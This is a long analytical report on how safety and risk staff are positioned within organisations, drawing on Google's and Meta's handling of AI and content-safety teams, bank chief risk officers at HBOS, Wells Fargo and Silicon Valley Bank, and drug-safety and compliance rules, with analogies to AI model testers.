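Testers might find it easier to delay a dangerous release under Walker than under Kavukcuoglu, but harder to publish a study that embarrasses Google during a legislative fight. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that some DeepMind employees saw the August changes as a further weakening of a once-independent unit. However, independence from headquarters is different from independence from the people building Gemini, and the team could hardly have had much of the latter before the move.

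### Google's earlier moves

Google had already tried several arrangements, and the most bitter dispute arose under research leadership. In 2020 its AI ethics researchers worked inside Google Research, separate from its lobbyists. Managers there told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the group, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment that December, describing it as a resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of the research division, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's bar for publication. Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Google wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* that it had changed its research review process after a prominent researcher left, to make the process more consistent and transparent.

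Whether or not Dean was right about the paper, a head of research has his own reasons to dislike a paper that criticises the technology his division is building. This episode counts against the argument that Google's testers were free to publish when they reported to research and lost that freedom when they reported to policy. Google responded immediately by putting its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes that as an attempt to stabilise the groups.

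A separate group, Responsible Innovation, checked Google's products and research against the company's AI principles. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reported that the company had moved the group into the Office of Compliance and Integrity for "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Walker oversees compliance, so the group came under the executive who also handles relations with governments. Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*, the charity's biography of him, lists both responsible innovation and government affairs.

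Google's 2022 update gives rare examples of what such reviewers did, though Google chose them. When its researchers built Imagen, a model that turns text into pictures, reviewers saw a risk of faked images of real people, and Google blocked the model from drawing people at all, even in internal tests. After users complained, the researchers generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could recognise the photorealistic ones, so they allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked real. Google still decided against a public release, partly because its own small assessment found that Imagen leaned towards people with lighter skin. Google published that finding, which is evidence that companies do not always hide awkward results.

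Google also uses the introduction to the same update to argue to lawmakers that AI is too important not to regulate well, and that legislation should lower risks "without unduly stifling innovation". It is not improper for a company to hold or publish that view. But the update combines advocacy with a safety record, and a reader of the Imagen case cannot tell whether Google left out an equally careful review with a less flattering outcome.

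The arrangement lasted little more than a year. Responsible Innovation lost its founder, Jen Gennai, and about 90% of its members moved to the trust and safety team, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Digital Watch says trust and safety was also part of global affairs; if so, most of the reviewers stayed in Walker's division. Working in a central team did not protect everyone's job. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety while others work* (2024) reports that in March 2024 Google laid off fewer than 10 of about 250 people in one trust and safety group, while it had others on standby over a weekend to deal with Gemini's problematic outputs.

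In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also promised more investment in AI testing within trust and safety. Google's explanation in August 2026 was that it wanted its responsibility teams closer to one another. Both aims are sensible, but they are difficult to achieve together when the teams are in different divisions. Google has not explained publicly why the first mattered more in 2024 and the second in 2026. The groups involved in the two changes overlap but are not identical. Even so, the changes suggest that testers at Google should not count on keeping the same reporting line for three years.

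### Facebook's lobbyists and its rules

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, managed lobbying and safety rules together for much longer than Google. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's staff mostly decided what people could post, while Google's team tests what a model can do. But both groups judge how much harm a product causes, and both work for companies whose success depends on governments.

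Joel Kaplan, a former White House deputy chief of staff under George W. Bush, ran Facebook's global public policy from 2014. He oversaw both the lobbyists and the content policy team, which wrote the rules on hate speech and other harmful posts. Alex Stamos, the company's chief security officer until 2018, said in 2020 that a core problem was that one organisation was responsible for both setting the platform's rules and keeping governments happy.

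A case in India that year shows how the problem could arise. Newley Purnell and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook employees had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from India's ruling party, should be banned for his calls to violence against Muslims. Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed applying the hate-speech rules to him. Her job included lobbying the Indian government. Current and former employees said she had warned that punishing the party's politicians would damage Facebook's business in India, its largest market by number of users.

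Facebook acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout but said that hers was not the only reason for leaving Singh on the platform. It banned him a few weeks after the article appeared. The exact words attributed to Das remain an allegation by staff, but Facebook's reply shows that someone responsible for relations with a government weighed in on whether to enforce a safety rule against a member of the ruling party. Her concern was market access, which is part of a policy executive's job.

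A dispute over Facebook's news feed is a less clear case. Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2020 that staff had proposed reducing the influence of extremely active users, many of them highly partisan, on what other people saw. Kaplan objected that this could be unfair, for example to a Girl Scout troop enthusiastically promoting its cookies. The dispute reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who approved the change but, according to people briefed on the meeting, cut its strength by 80%.

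Kaplan may have been protecting conservative publishers, as critics inside the company suspected. He may also have been right that a rule aimed at spam and extremism would catch harmless enthusiasts, and a company needs someone to point that out. The engineers who made the proposal did not report to him, and Zuckerberg heard both sides. A different reporting line for content policy would not have changed this decision, because Kaplan's influence came from his place in the review and from Zuckerberg's willingness to listen to him.

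In a December 2020 memo titled "Political Influences on Content Policy", a Facebook data scientist wrote that public policy staff commonly vetoed launches that would significantly hurt politically sensitive people and organisations. The memo became public with the files that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the US authorities. It is a genuine internal document, but it gives one employee's opinion and does not prove his claim. Facebook responded to such complaints by saying that big decisions draw on teams with different perspectives, and it called talk of a single powerful executive a conspiracy theory.

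Unlike Facebook, Twitter ran its trust and safety team separately from the people who dealt with governments before Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Both groups still came under Vijaya Gadde, the executive for legal, policy and trust. But a Twitter lobbyist who disliked a decision had to persuade a colleague or appeal to their shared boss, while at Facebook the lobbyists' own boss also managed the people who wrote the rules. Twitter's example shows that a large platform can keep the two jobs apart, but not that doing so improves its rules, since Twitter's decisions about politicians were also bitterly disputed.

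### What Facebook told outsiders

The evidence is stronger for control over publication. In August 2021 Facebook released a report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States during the second quarter, which was full of recipes and other harmless material. Davey Alba and Ryan Mac of the New York Times then revealed that Facebook had prepared a first-quarter report and shelved it. The most viewed link in that report was a news story suggesting that a coronavirus vaccine might have caused a doctor's death, and executives had worried about how the report would look. Facebook published it the day after the article appeared, and said it had wanted to fix some problems in its system first.

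In this case, anyone can read the withheld document. The executives in the reported discussion came from marketing and communications, so the case provides little evidence about lobbyists in particular. It does show how selection and timing work together. Someone who saw only the second report would have learned nothing false about the second quarter but would have formed the wrong idea of the year.

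Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that the company funds to review its decisions about posts, asked the company about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra review before Facebook enforced its rules against them. Facebook's carefully worded reply was that it used the system for "a small number of decisions". Horwitz reported in September 2021, from internal documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The next month the board concluded that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and the company accepted that its phrase could come across as misleading. Facebook said the number had seemed small compared with everything else its teams handled, which may well be how the writer of the phrase saw it, but the reply still misinformed the board.

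In November 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on a filing by American school districts that were suing Meta. The districts alleged that in 2020 the company studied people who gave up Facebook for a week and found that they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and told staff that existing media coverage of the company had tainted the results. According to the filing, researchers privately assured Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, that the conclusions were valid. The districts also alleged that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

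If all of that is accurate, it is a nearly pure case of the policy leadership conflict, because the executive responsible for relations with Congress knew of evidence that Congress did not get. But the plaintiffs selected the messages, and the underlying documents were not public when Reuters described them. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. The objection is at least plausible, since people who give up Facebook for an experiment know they have done so and may report feeling better because they expect to. Such a flaw would justify publishing the study with a warning or running a better one, but it is a poorer reason for not telling legislators that the question had been studied.

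### Chatbot rules and child-safety research in 2025

By 2025 Meta was applying a similar process to AI. In August Horwitz reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, and removed the examples about children after Reuters asked about them. It said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

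This evidence shows unusually clearly who approved the passage, but it reveals little about their reasons. Nothing in it suggests that the policy staff wanted the passage, and three other kinds of specialist also approved it. It does weaken one argument for policy leadership, that people who deal with legislators every day should be the first to see that a rule will cause outrage. Including policy staff among the approvers did not provide that foresight, and a US senator announced an investigation the day after the article.

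The following month two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual reality products. They accused Meta's lawyers of controlling research on children. Sattizahn said a family in Germany told his team that adults had sexually propositioned a child in virtual reality, and that Meta then had the evidence deleted. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information gathered from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. It called the researchers' claims nonsense built on selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and wellbeing, in that part of the business since the start of 2022.

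The testimony is sworn, but both witnesses are in a dispute with their former employer. Some of the documents that they and two current employees gave to Congress support a narrower claim. According to the Washington Post, soon after Haugen's disclosures in 2021, researchers were advised on how to handle sensitive subjects. They could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the work from disclosure, or write more cautiously and avoid terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

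Meta's count of 180 studies does not resolve that concern, because a company can approve many studies while lawyers influence the research questions and the wording of the results. The advice does not prove that anyone suppressed a finding either, since most large companies tell their employees not to offer legal conclusions they are unqualified to reach. But a researcher who follows it may stop describing her findings in terms that a senior executive, or later a regulator, would recognise as a warning.

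Lawyers and lobbyists have different aims, and a lawyer may well tell the company to fix a danger that a lobbyist would rather keep quiet. But both can have reasons to keep a finding inside the company, and their departments are often under the same executive, as they are at Google. US authorities have considered the risk from lawyers serious enough to require some drug companies not to have their compliance officers report to the general counsel.

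## Rank, pay and access to the board: bank chief risk officers

Bank risk staff do much the same job as people who test AI models. They judge whether a loan or trade is safe enough, and they often work for people who will earn more if it is approved. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have tried to protect that judgement by giving chief risk officers higher rank and direct access to the board, and by making rules about their pay. Many banks have now had risk officers for years, so researchers can compare strong ones with weak ones.

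### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 when Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland, set out to grow quickly. It failed in October 2008 and needed a government rescue. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, found that the bank appraised its executives against a list of qualities headed "HBOS DNA". The list included courage, pace and "heroic optimism" but nothing about weighing risk.

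Paul Moore became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS in January 2004. He oversaw managers' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator. Risk.net's *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* noted that he reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis. That autumn HBOS was planning a more senior post, group risk director, which it created in January 2005, and it intended to appoint Jo Dawson, who had a background in sales. On 25 October Ellis told the FSA in confidence that Moore would work for her. By Moore's account, the bank told him two weeks later that he was redundant.

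Moore complained to the FSA in December that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for doing his job well, and that Dawson was not fit for hers. In 2009 he made his case publicly in written evidence to Parliament. He compared his job to chasing an oil tanker in a rowing boat and trying to slow it down, according to StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, and said he had urged the board to slow the bank's growth. By then Crosby was deputy chairman of the FSA, and he resigned as the evidence came out. The FCA and PRA found no sign that he had used that position to influence the supervision of HBOS.

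According to the BBC, HBOS said Moore had lost his job in a restructuring and that his successor, Dawson, had 20 years' experience in banking and reported directly to the chief executive, Crosby. Moore replied in The Herald that the regulator required somebody to hold his role, so the bank could not have made it redundant. But HBOS was right about the reporting line. Moore had reported to the finance director, while Dawson reported to Crosby and sat on the executive committee, so the role's formal rank had risen.

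HBOS also had support from an outside report it had commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG, which interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours to investigate Moore's allegations. In April 2005, KPMG concluded that Moore's poor relationships with senior colleagues were a key factor in his departure, and that it had seen no evidence he left because he did his job too well. Crosby complained that the investigators had interviewed "far too many people for far too long", which suggests the investigation was not a whitewash.

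But KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, and Moore had once been a partner there. In 2009 the FSA maintained that the investigators were independent enough, according to The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years*. Six years later the FCA and PRA called the choice of KPMG inappropriate even by the standards of the time, though they added that Moore had not objected to it. KPMG had relied partly on the bank's non-executive directors, who were outspoken in criticising Moore. Their criticism is hard to interpret, because someone whose job is to challenge managers will probably get on badly with some of them if he does it well.

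### What the inquiries found

When an FSA supervisor questioned Dawson's appointment in January 2005, Crosby replied that she had to succeed to use the post as "a launch pad for a more senior role". She moved to such a role after about a year. Two more risk directors followed before the bank failed, neither with a background in risk. None of the three stayed longer than 18 months.

A risk director who hopes to run a division next year has good reason not to quarrel with the people who run divisions now. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' 2013 report on HBOS, as reproduced in Bright Law's *Case study*, said that knowing their hopes of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank had fatally weakened all three risk directors. It called the weakness of group risk "a matter of design, not accident". Reporting directly to the chief executive could not have solved this, because he would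 choose their next job.

Dawson told the commission that her role carried influence but no authority, and that group risk could not veto any decision. She told the regulators that her team had little part in business planning and was not invited to the meetings where the chief executive and finance director challenged each division's draft plans. She had access to the chief executive but not to those meetings, where he decided how fast each division should grow.

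The risk staff inside each division reported to the head of that division, and their pay depended partly on its performance. In practice, the heads of the corporate and international divisions approved each other's large loans. Group risk sampled loans afterwards, but only to check whether staff had followed the approval process. Internal audit did not judge the quality of lending decisions either, because it thought that group risk or the business had the necessary expertise. So nobody outside the lending divisions routinely checked the quality of the loans.

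The losses that destroyed HBOS came from its corporate, international and treasury divisions. The commission estimated that those losses alone would have made the bank insolvent, according to UK Parliament's summary of its findings (2013). Moore's complaint was mainly about the retail division, and he told the FSA that he had good relations with the other divisions, so it would be wrong to blame the bank's failure on his dismissal.

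In March 2005 Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk, gave the FSA a less famous but more accurate warning. She said that senior managers placed little weight on improving risk management within the business lines, and she doubted that the bank would meet new international standards for measuring its risks. She was substantially right, but she also had a conflict of interest, because she had been a candidate for Dawson's job. The FSA's supervisors noted that this "might provide some colour" as to why she was so negative. They kept asking about the effectiveness of group risk, but the FCA and PRA found no significant investigation of what she had told them.

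### The rules on risk officers since the crisis

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, revised its advice in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). In February 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) put a shorter, consolidated version of all its guidelines out for comment until 26 June. The consultancy Starling reports that the committee had "no intention to introduce new expectations". The text on risk officers in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) asks large or complex banks for four main protections:

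- The chief risk officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee, and can meet them with no executives in the room.
- The board or the committee approves her appointment, dismissal, pay and budget.
- She holds no second executive job, such as finance director, and manages nothing that earns revenue.
- If the bank removes her, it discloses this publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor.

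These protections cover more of a manager's powers than a new reporting line alone would. The guidelines also allow staff to move between business and risk jobs, which can help each side understand the other, but advise against letting anyone oversee activities they used to run. That advice would have been a problem for Dawson, whose new team oversaw the advisory sales business she had just left.

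The guidelines also distinguish between approving a loan and vetoing it. A risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans learns about them early, but may later have to criticise a loan she voted for, so some banks give her only a veto. A head of model testing could face the same problem if she has to approve every release, because she then has a stake in each one. She would be freer to say later that a release was a mistake if she only had the power to stop releases.

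The Basel text is guidance, and each country decides how to apply it. In the United States, Congress told the Federal Reserve in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 to require risk committees at large banks, which it did in 2014 through Regulation YY. As published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the regulation requires that the chief risk officer "report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer", and that her pay be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. At the larger banks, the committee must also receive her reports at least quarterly.

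Regulation YY protects the risk officer's job less than the Basel guidelines do. The chief executive remains one of the officer's two bosses, and the board does not have to approve the officer's dismissal. Guidelines issued in 2014 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, add that protection by having the board or its risk committee approve the appointment, removal and pay of a bank's chief risk executive. They also bar executives of profit-making units from overseeing independent risk staff.

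Regulation YY requires banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, and it adds further duties at $100 billion. A 2018 law raised the threshold for the committee from $10 billion. The wording on risk officers was unchanged in a version of the Code of Federal Regulations checked in February 2026. For large foreign banks, the regulation requires the risk officer of the American business to report to that business's risk committee and to the bank's global chief risk officer, which keeps that officer outside the local chief executive's formal reporting line. The Comptroller's guidelines also start at $50 billion, but in December 2025 the agency proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would cover only the very largest banks.

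The central criticism in Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) is that the rules specify who must be told about risk but not how much risk is too much. Shareholders of a bank gain from its successful bets, while depositors, taxpayers and the wider economy bear part of the loss from the worst ones, so shareholders want more risk than is good for the public. Congress meant the committees to protect the financial system, but the Federal Reserve never told them to put safety ahead of shareholder value, except in one provision on running short of cash. Their duties are mostly procedural, such as approving policies, receiving reports and keeping records.

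A risk officer can therefore have excellent access to a board that wants to take the risk. The same could happen at an AI developer if the directors wanted to release a model before a competitor did. Direct access to the board would help the testers get their finding heard, but it would not make the directors care about people outside the company.

### Are banks with stronger risk officers safer?

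In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Part of it measures the risk officer's standing: whether the company had one, whether she was an executive officer, whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest measures the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had relevant experience. They combined these measures into one score, giving most weight to the features that tended to occur together.

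Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Companies that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. The pattern also held across the whole period when the researchers used each company's score from the previous year and controlled for differences such as size.

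The index measures rank and pay more than reporting lines. Daniel Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, using a sample of up to 372 American banks. In 2007 and 2008, share returns and return on equity were significantly better at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at banks whose risk officer reported to someone else, usually the chief executive. Better returns in those years mostly meant smaller losses. The usual marks of good governance, such as an independent board, did not help, and some were associated with worse results.

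This is the most direct evidence that it matters whether a risk officer answers to the board or the chief executive, but it falls well short of proof. A cautious bank may both give its risk officer a direct line to the board and make fewer bad loans, without the line having any effect on the loans. Suppose that 50 banks are cautious and 50 are bold. Heavy losses hit 10% of the cautious banks and 30% of the bold ones, whatever their risk officers do. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have strong risk officers, the expected losses are as follows:

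| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Expected number with heavy losses | Share with heavy losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 14% |
| Weak or no risk officer | 10 | 40 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 26% |

In this example, banks with strong risk officers look almost twice as safe, even though the officers have no effect. Researchers can control for a bank's size and past profits, but caution is hard to measure. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any trait that never changes. That method does not help if a new chief executive makes a bank more cautious and promotes the risk officer at the same time. Aebi and his colleagues studied a single crisis, before the reforms made direct reporting to the board common, so a few unusual banks could have influenced their result.

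Both studies also rely heavily on shareholder returns. A bank whose shares fell less than its rivals' was not necessarily safer for depositors, especially when investors expected the government to rescue some banks and not others.

### When risk officers encourage risk

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), by contrast, found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks increased their holdings of new and complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. The study followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010, almost the same period that Ellul and Yerramilli covered.

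Pernell and her co-authors offer two explanations. One is that many risk officers had learned from modern finance that their job was to help the bank earn as much as possible for each unit of risk, rather than to keep risk as low as possible. New derivatives seemed ideal for this because they let a bank sell some risks and buy others, and the risk officers' models made the results look safe. These officers sincerely agreed with the traders, so the traders did not need to pressure them.

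The other explanation draws on moral licensing, the finding by psychologists that people who have just done something virtuous sometimes feel freer to behave badly. Pernell and her co-authors argue that something similar happens in organisations. Once a bank has a risk officer, its traders and executives may watch their own risks less closely because that is now somebody else's job. If the risk officer catches less than they used to catch themselves, the appointment leaves the bank worse off.

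This evidence is also open to doubt. A bank that planned to buy complicated derivatives might sensibly have hired a risk officer first, in which case the plan caused the appointment. Holding more derivatives also does not necessarily mean losing more money, because some banks use them to protect against losses. But these objections are no stronger than those against the favourable studies, so believing only the research that supports the reform would be inconsistent.

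The findings may differ because Pernell and her co-authors measured whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing the officer had. A weak officer might give everyone an excuse to relax without restraining anybody, while a strong one might restrain people enough to make up for it. This fits the licensing explanation fairly well, but not the explanation based on professional beliefs, because a powerful officer who thinks new derivatives are a good idea can get the bank to buy more of them than a weak one could.

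For an AI developer, the licensing explanation implies that promoting the head of safety could lead engineers to do fewer checks of their own. The explanation based on beliefs implies that how the head of safety uses a higher rank depends on whether they see the job as getting models released with acceptable safeguards or as finding reasons not to release them.

### A dotted line at Wells Fargo

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Up to two million accounts were suspect. The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation, which the law firm Shearman & Sterling helped carry out, and published the results in April 2017.

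The accounts came from the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, was responsible for the sales targets. The division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary reporting line to Michael Loughlin, the company's chief risk officer, so she was supposed to challenge her own boss's sales methods. Loughlin could ask questions and try to persuade, but the company's culture was to let each division run its own affairs.

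The investigators concluded that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson failed to escalate problems and hindered others who tried to. They withheld from the board the number of employees the bank had fired for improper sales, and the directors learned that it was about 5,300 only from the 2016 settlement. Russ Anderson contested charges that the Comptroller later brought against her. Whatever her share of the blame, the reporting line made the job hard for anyone who held it.

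This case is better evidence about dotted-line reporting than the statistical studies, because the investigators could trace a particular piece of information and see where it stopped. It also shows that a strong position at headquarters isn't enough. Loughlin had access to the board, and from 2014 the directors' papers listed sales practices as a notable risk. But the people who had the facts showing how serious the risk was worked in the division and answered to Tolstedt. Wells Fargo later moved divisional risk staff into the central risk organisation.

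At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a chief safety officer who reports to the board while the people who run the tests report to the head of product. She would know only what the testers told her, even though her title and access to the board would look impressive from outside. To tell her more, a tester would have to risk an argument with the head of product.

A single case cannot show how often dotted-line reporting fails. Other divisions with the same arrangement did not produce millions of suspect accounts, and the investigators put much of the blame on the sales targets. Without those targets, the arrangement might have done no visible harm.

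### An empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets, so Regulation YY required its parent company to have a chief risk officer. Laura Izurieta left that role in April 2022, and nobody held it permanently until Kim Olson started around the end of the year. Interest rates rose sharply during those roughly eight months. The bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

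Regulation YY requires a bank to appoint a risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves. The board's risk committee remained in place and met 18 times in 2022, far more than the required four. But according to Wishnick, it tolerated breaches of important internal limits and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising rates. The bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

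The bank had bought most of the long-term bonds that ruined it before Izurieta left, so the vacancy alone does not explain the failure. It had also been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, on and off, since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, when the bank's model showed such a breach in April 2022, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This reduced the reported risk without changing the bonds the bank held. A good risk officer should object to that, but it is difficult to know whether this board would have listened.

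Credit Suisse had a risk committee for its American business under the same regime, but Wishnick points out that the committee allowed the bank to lose $5.5 billion by lending to one rich man's investment firm. At both banks, the required committee let dangerous positions stand. The two failures do not prove that risk committees are useless, because nobody can count the disasters that other committees prevented.

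A company can easily prevent a gap in oversight when its risk officer leaves by naming a deputy in advance. The deputy takes over her access to the board and her power to stop things on the day she leaves. Without a deputy, an executive who finds the risk officer inconvenient can delay hiring her replacement and go several months unchallenged.

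## A safety officer named in law: drug companies

European drug law guards against a vacancy like the one at Silicon Valley Bank. Any company that sells a medicine in the European Union must have a named safety officer at its disposal "permanently and continuously", with cover for absences. The safety officer also has a direct line to the regulator, in contrast to bank rules, under which a risk officer's warnings go to the board and the chief executive.

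Medicines need monitoring after approval because the trials before approval are small. For a drug taken for years to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally recommended testing on 1,500 patients, only 100 of whom need to take it for a year. These figures come from *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,500 has only about a 14% chance of including a case. Pharmacovigilance means finding such harms once a drug is on sale and deciding what to do about them.

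### From a skin reaction to a withdrawal

Suppose that in 2002 an American woman takes the painkiller Bextra and her skin blisters and peels. Her doctor suspects the drug and can report the case to the manufacturer or the FDA, but he has no duty to. If he tells the manufacturer, it must pass the report to the FDA within 15 days, because the reaction is serious and the drug's label does not mention it. The manufacturer can leave milder or already known reactions for a periodic report.

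At the FDA, the case joins a database that was receiving more than 400,000 reports a year by 2006. A safety evaluator, usually a pharmacist, looks for similar cases and asks whether another drug or an illness could explain them. An epidemiologist may then divide the number of cases by the number of prescriptions, but doctors report only some of the cases they see. If there are 30 reported cases in 10 million prescriptions for a new drug and 5 in the same number for an older one, the new drug looks six times as dangerous. If doctors report one in five cases for the new drug, because they are watching it closely, and one in ten for the familiar one, the true numbers are 150 and 50, and the new drug is only three times as dangerous. Nobody knows what share of cases doctors report, so two competent people can draw different conclusions from the same database.

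That happened with Bextra. In 2002, after the manufacturer pointed out a risk of serious skin reactions, the FDA's safety staff found several cases and recommended a label change, which the manufacturer made that year. The staff analysed the reactions five more times over the next two years. In March 2004 they estimated the risk at 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs and recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind. The FDA office that approves new drugs disagreed at first and asked for another comparison, but accepted the warning about five months later. In early 2005 two committees of outside experts, who were looking mainly at heart risks, advised keeping Bextra on the market. The FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw it anyway that April, partly because of the skin reactions.

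The FDA had to ask for a withdrawal because it rarely forces a drug off the market. According to GAO, manufacturers had withdrawn ten drugs for safety reasons since 2000, all voluntarily. At that time the FDA also had to negotiate most label changes. The company's own safety staff therefore mattered a great deal, because they often saw a problem first and helped decide how hard the company would resist the FDA.

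### The qualified person in European law

Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, requires each drug company to appoint a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", who must live and work in the EU. This person is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's system for monitoring harm from its medicines. The company must give the person's name and contact details to the authorities.

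The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012) explains the requirement in more detail. Under its first part, Module I, the qualified person keeps an overview of the safety of all the company's products and any emerging concerns. She helps review and sign off the plans for safety studies that regulators require, makes sure the data the company submits are correct and complete, and contributes to decisions on warnings and restrictions. She is also the single point of contact for regulators, 24 hours a day, and makes sure they get full and prompt answers.

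The company, in turn, must tell her about emerging safety concerns and give her access to its database of adverse reactions. An EU regulation of 2012 adds that she must have "sufficient authority to influence the performance of the quality system". It also requires an organisation chart showing who reports to whom among managers and supervisors, including her. Companies keep such details in a master file, which regulators can inspect or require them to hand over within seven days.

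But the law does not specify who the safety officer reports to. It does not guarantee her access to the board or stop a commercial executive from setting her pay or dismissing her. She can be a contractor. If she reported to the head of marketing, an inspector could ask how she had sufficient authority, but the reporting line alone would not put the company in breach. She also has no personal power to withdraw a drug. Her protection comes mainly from her duty to make sure regulators get full answers to their questions, a duty her manager cannot remove.

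The directive also limits what a manager can do with an awkward finding. A company must send regulators any new information that might change the balance of a drug's benefits and risks, including positive and negative trial results. It must tell regulators about any planned public announcement of a safety concern before or at the same time as the public, and the announcement must be objective and not misleading. A policy executive at a drug company therefore has less control over what officials learn than the executives at Google and Meta had over much of their companies' research.

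These rules still depend on information reaching the safety staff. In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had not properly assessed about 80,000 reports from a programme that helped American patients use its products. More than 15,000 of the reports concerned deaths. Many of the patients were seriously ill, and a European review concluded the next year that the missing reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for any of the drugs. Roche had a qualified person throughout, but the reports came in outside the normal safety channels and nobody made sure they reached her department.

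### Why American regulators separate compliance from lawyers

Bextra also played a part in the best-known American rule on reporting lines. In 2009 its manufacturer, Pfizer, agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle cases over the marketing of several drugs. A Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty to promoting Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve, partly because of safety concerns. Pfizer also signed a corporate integrity agreement, which usually lasts five years. Under such an agreement, a company accepts close supervision by the health department's inspector general, who in return lets it keep selling to public health programmes such as Medicare.

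These agreements typically require a compliance officer who is not the general counsel or finance chief and does not report to either. Pfizer's compliance chief, who had reported to the general counsel, began reporting to the chief executive. Lewis Morris, then the inspector general's chief counsel, said that lawyers tell a company whether it can do something, compliance staff tell it whether it should, and senior managers ought to hear both. According to the legal website JD Supra, the inspector general's office had been pressing for this separation since the 1990s.

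In November 2023 the inspector general's office, HHS OIG, recommended the same arrangement to all health care organisations. The advice is voluntary, but Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that integrity agreements already largely required it. The compliance officer should report either to the board or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. She should not give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does, because the guidance says she must be free of other duties that might impair her ability to identify and raise risks. A general counsel defending the company in court has such a duty, as does a finance chief who has promised investors a certain profit.

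HHS OIG also advises the board to meet her at least quarterly, to close part of each meeting to executives, and to make sure she can report bad news "without fear of personal or financial repercussions". The private sessions should follow a regular schedule, because managers may become suspicious if the board calls one only when something is wrong.

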